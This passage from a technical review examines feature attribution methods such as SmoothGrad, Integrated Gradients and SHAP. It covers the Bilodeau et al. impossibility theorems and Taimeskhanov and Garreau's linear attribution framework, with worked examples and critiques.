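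SmoothGrad does better in one respect, because its scores are the slopes of a fitted line that one can test on fresh noisy copies of the input. In the matching-signs example, the line is flat, so the zeros are correct slopes. The test also shows that this linear description explains none of the variation in the classifier's output.

Under the guarantee by Li and colleagues, averaging out a feature with a small functional Fisher score causes only a small loss. This prediction is useful because one can measure whether the loss is as small as guaranteed. Removal benchmarks do not test the guarantee, because they replace pixels with a fixed colour or filled-in values and measure accuracy.

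### What the impossibility theorems cover

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn the demand for a checkable prediction into a statistical test. A user sees an attribution map and has to decide between two descriptions of the model near an input, such as whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the output. The theorem has four premises:

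1. The method is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the output at the input minus the average output over a baseline distribution.
2. The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.
3. The baseline distribution includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user cares about.
4. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size qualify.

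No test based on the scores can guarantee better results than guessing. For any such test, the worst-case rate of correct detections across models is no higher than the worst-case rate of false alarms.

An example with one feature, constructed here but following their proof, shows why. Let the input be 0, the baseline 2, and the neighbourhood the interval from −1 to 1. One model equals z inside the interval, then falls from 1 at z = 1 to 0 at z = 2. The other equals −z inside the interval, then rises from −1 at z = 1 to 0 at z = 2. Completeness requires the score to be f(0) − f(2), which is 0 for both, although one model increases at the input and the other decreases. Changing both models' value at z = 2 can give them any other shared score. With more features, linearity reduces the problem to the one-feature case.

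The result also holds outside contrived worst cases. With a suitable baseline, a complete and linear score has the wrong sign at x = 1 more than a quarter of the time for models of the form axⁿ − x whose coefficient a is drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution.

The theorem limits what a user can learn from methods that are both complete and linear. Two recent papers misdescribe it. Caraker and colleagues write that it proves completeness and linearity incompatible, and Sarpong and Commey present it as a conflict between reasonable desiderata. But Bilodeau and colleagues prove in their appendix that Integrated Gradients (under mild smoothness conditions) and SHAP, the best-known method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

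Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods does not cover noise-averaged gradients. They list SmoothGrad among the methods that do not satisfy both properties. By their definitions, SmoothGrad is linear but not complete, because for the function 3x it returns 3 at every input, not the difference between two outputs that completeness requires. SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad and the functional Fisher terms are not complete either.

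Nevertheless, a similar argument works against SmoothGrad when the noise reaches beyond the neighbourhood. Suppose σ = 1 and a model has a slope of 1 between −1 and 1 and a slope of about −2.15 everywhere else. About 68% of the noisy copies of the input 0 fall inside the interval, so the SmoothGrad score is 0.683 × 1 − 0.317 × 2.15 ≈ 0. Reversing every slope gives a model that behaves in the opposite way near the input but has the same score.

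With σ = 0.1, the trick would need slopes of about 10²² outside the interval, which no realistic network has. SmoothGrad can therefore be informative about a neighbourhood if the noise mostly stays inside it and the model's slopes are limited. (This extension is derived here.)

Bilodeau and colleagues also state that the raw gradient can perfectly detect whether the output changes within a sufficiently small neighbourhood. Their proof chooses the neighbourhood after fixing the model, but a user has to choose it in advance. For any fixed neighbourhood, a function could be flat at the input and rise just before the edge, so its gradient at the input would be the same as a constant function's. The guarantee therefore needs an extra condition, added in this report, that limits how quickly the gradient can change.

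In the experiments, ten networks were retrained on each of five tabular and three image datasets. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing on almost every task. SmoothGrad, the raw gradient and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks but failed on others. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing. The questions concerned changes to a single pixel, so the image results do not rule out that the methods provide useful information about larger regions.

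They recommend defining the task and then evaluating the model directly. For example, they estimate that testing whether an output reacts to ten watermark pixels would take roughly 20,000 evaluations to detect a 1% reaction to a 5% change over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The estimate assumes that the model's slope is at most 1, and the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

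### Attribution from first principles

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, respond to such problems by dropping completeness and sensitivity (the axiom that an unused feature gets zero). They show that a method which satisfies these two axioms and linearity, and changes gradually with the model, must equal the gradient multiplied by the input's distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. The remainder is small for nearly linear models, but their limit on it grows with the number of features, so for photographs the method can still differ greatly from that product.

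They keep only linearity, in a stronger form: the scores of a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores. Then they build an attribution in three steps:

1. Choose scores for the simplest models, which output 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it.
2. Approximate the real model by a weighted sum of many small rectangles.
3. Add up the scores with the same weights, and let the rectangles shrink.

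In the example with two features between 0 and 1, a feature scores 0 if its value lies outside the rectangle's range for that feature. Otherwise, its score is the length of the rectangle's other side. If the rectangle runs from 0.2 to 0.4 in feature 1 and from 0.1 to 0.9 in feature 2, an input inside it gets a score of 0.8 for feature 1 and 0.2 for feature 2. Feature 1 scores higher because its range is narrower and so harder to fall within. In the limit, the score of feature 1 is the model's average output when feature 1 keeps its value and feature 2 varies uniformly.

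The hard cases show what this example leaves out. Move both to the unit square, with the boundary at 0.5. With matching signs, both features score 0.5 at every input. In the near-copy case, the unused feature also scores 0.5, the model's average output. Subtracting that average gives the unused feature zero, but it also gives zero to both features of the matching-signs classifier, just as single-feature information does. (These checks are made here.)

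The example is only one choice within a broader framework. By a classical theorem of analysis, every linear attribution that changes continuously with the model is an integral of the model's output against some signed weighting of the input space. By Stein's lemma, SmoothGrad has this form too, apart from the noise that leaves the unit cube. Its weighting is positive where feature i is above its original value and negative where it is below. The raw gradient has no such form, because a tiny ripple can change it by a large amount. SmoothGrad-Squared and the functional Fisher score are not linear in the model, so the framework excludes them. (The placing of these methods is worked out here.)

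Taimeskhanov and Garreau therefore characterise a family of methods and leave the choice of weighting open. Observational and interventional averages both belong to the family, so the dispute over the model and the data becomes a choice between weightings. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest choosing the weighting by optimising an evaluation metric, and work this out for linear models with known weights. Their metric is recall, the share of truly important features that score above a threshold. A method that gives every feature a high score has perfect recall, so the metric needs as much justification as the weighting it would select.
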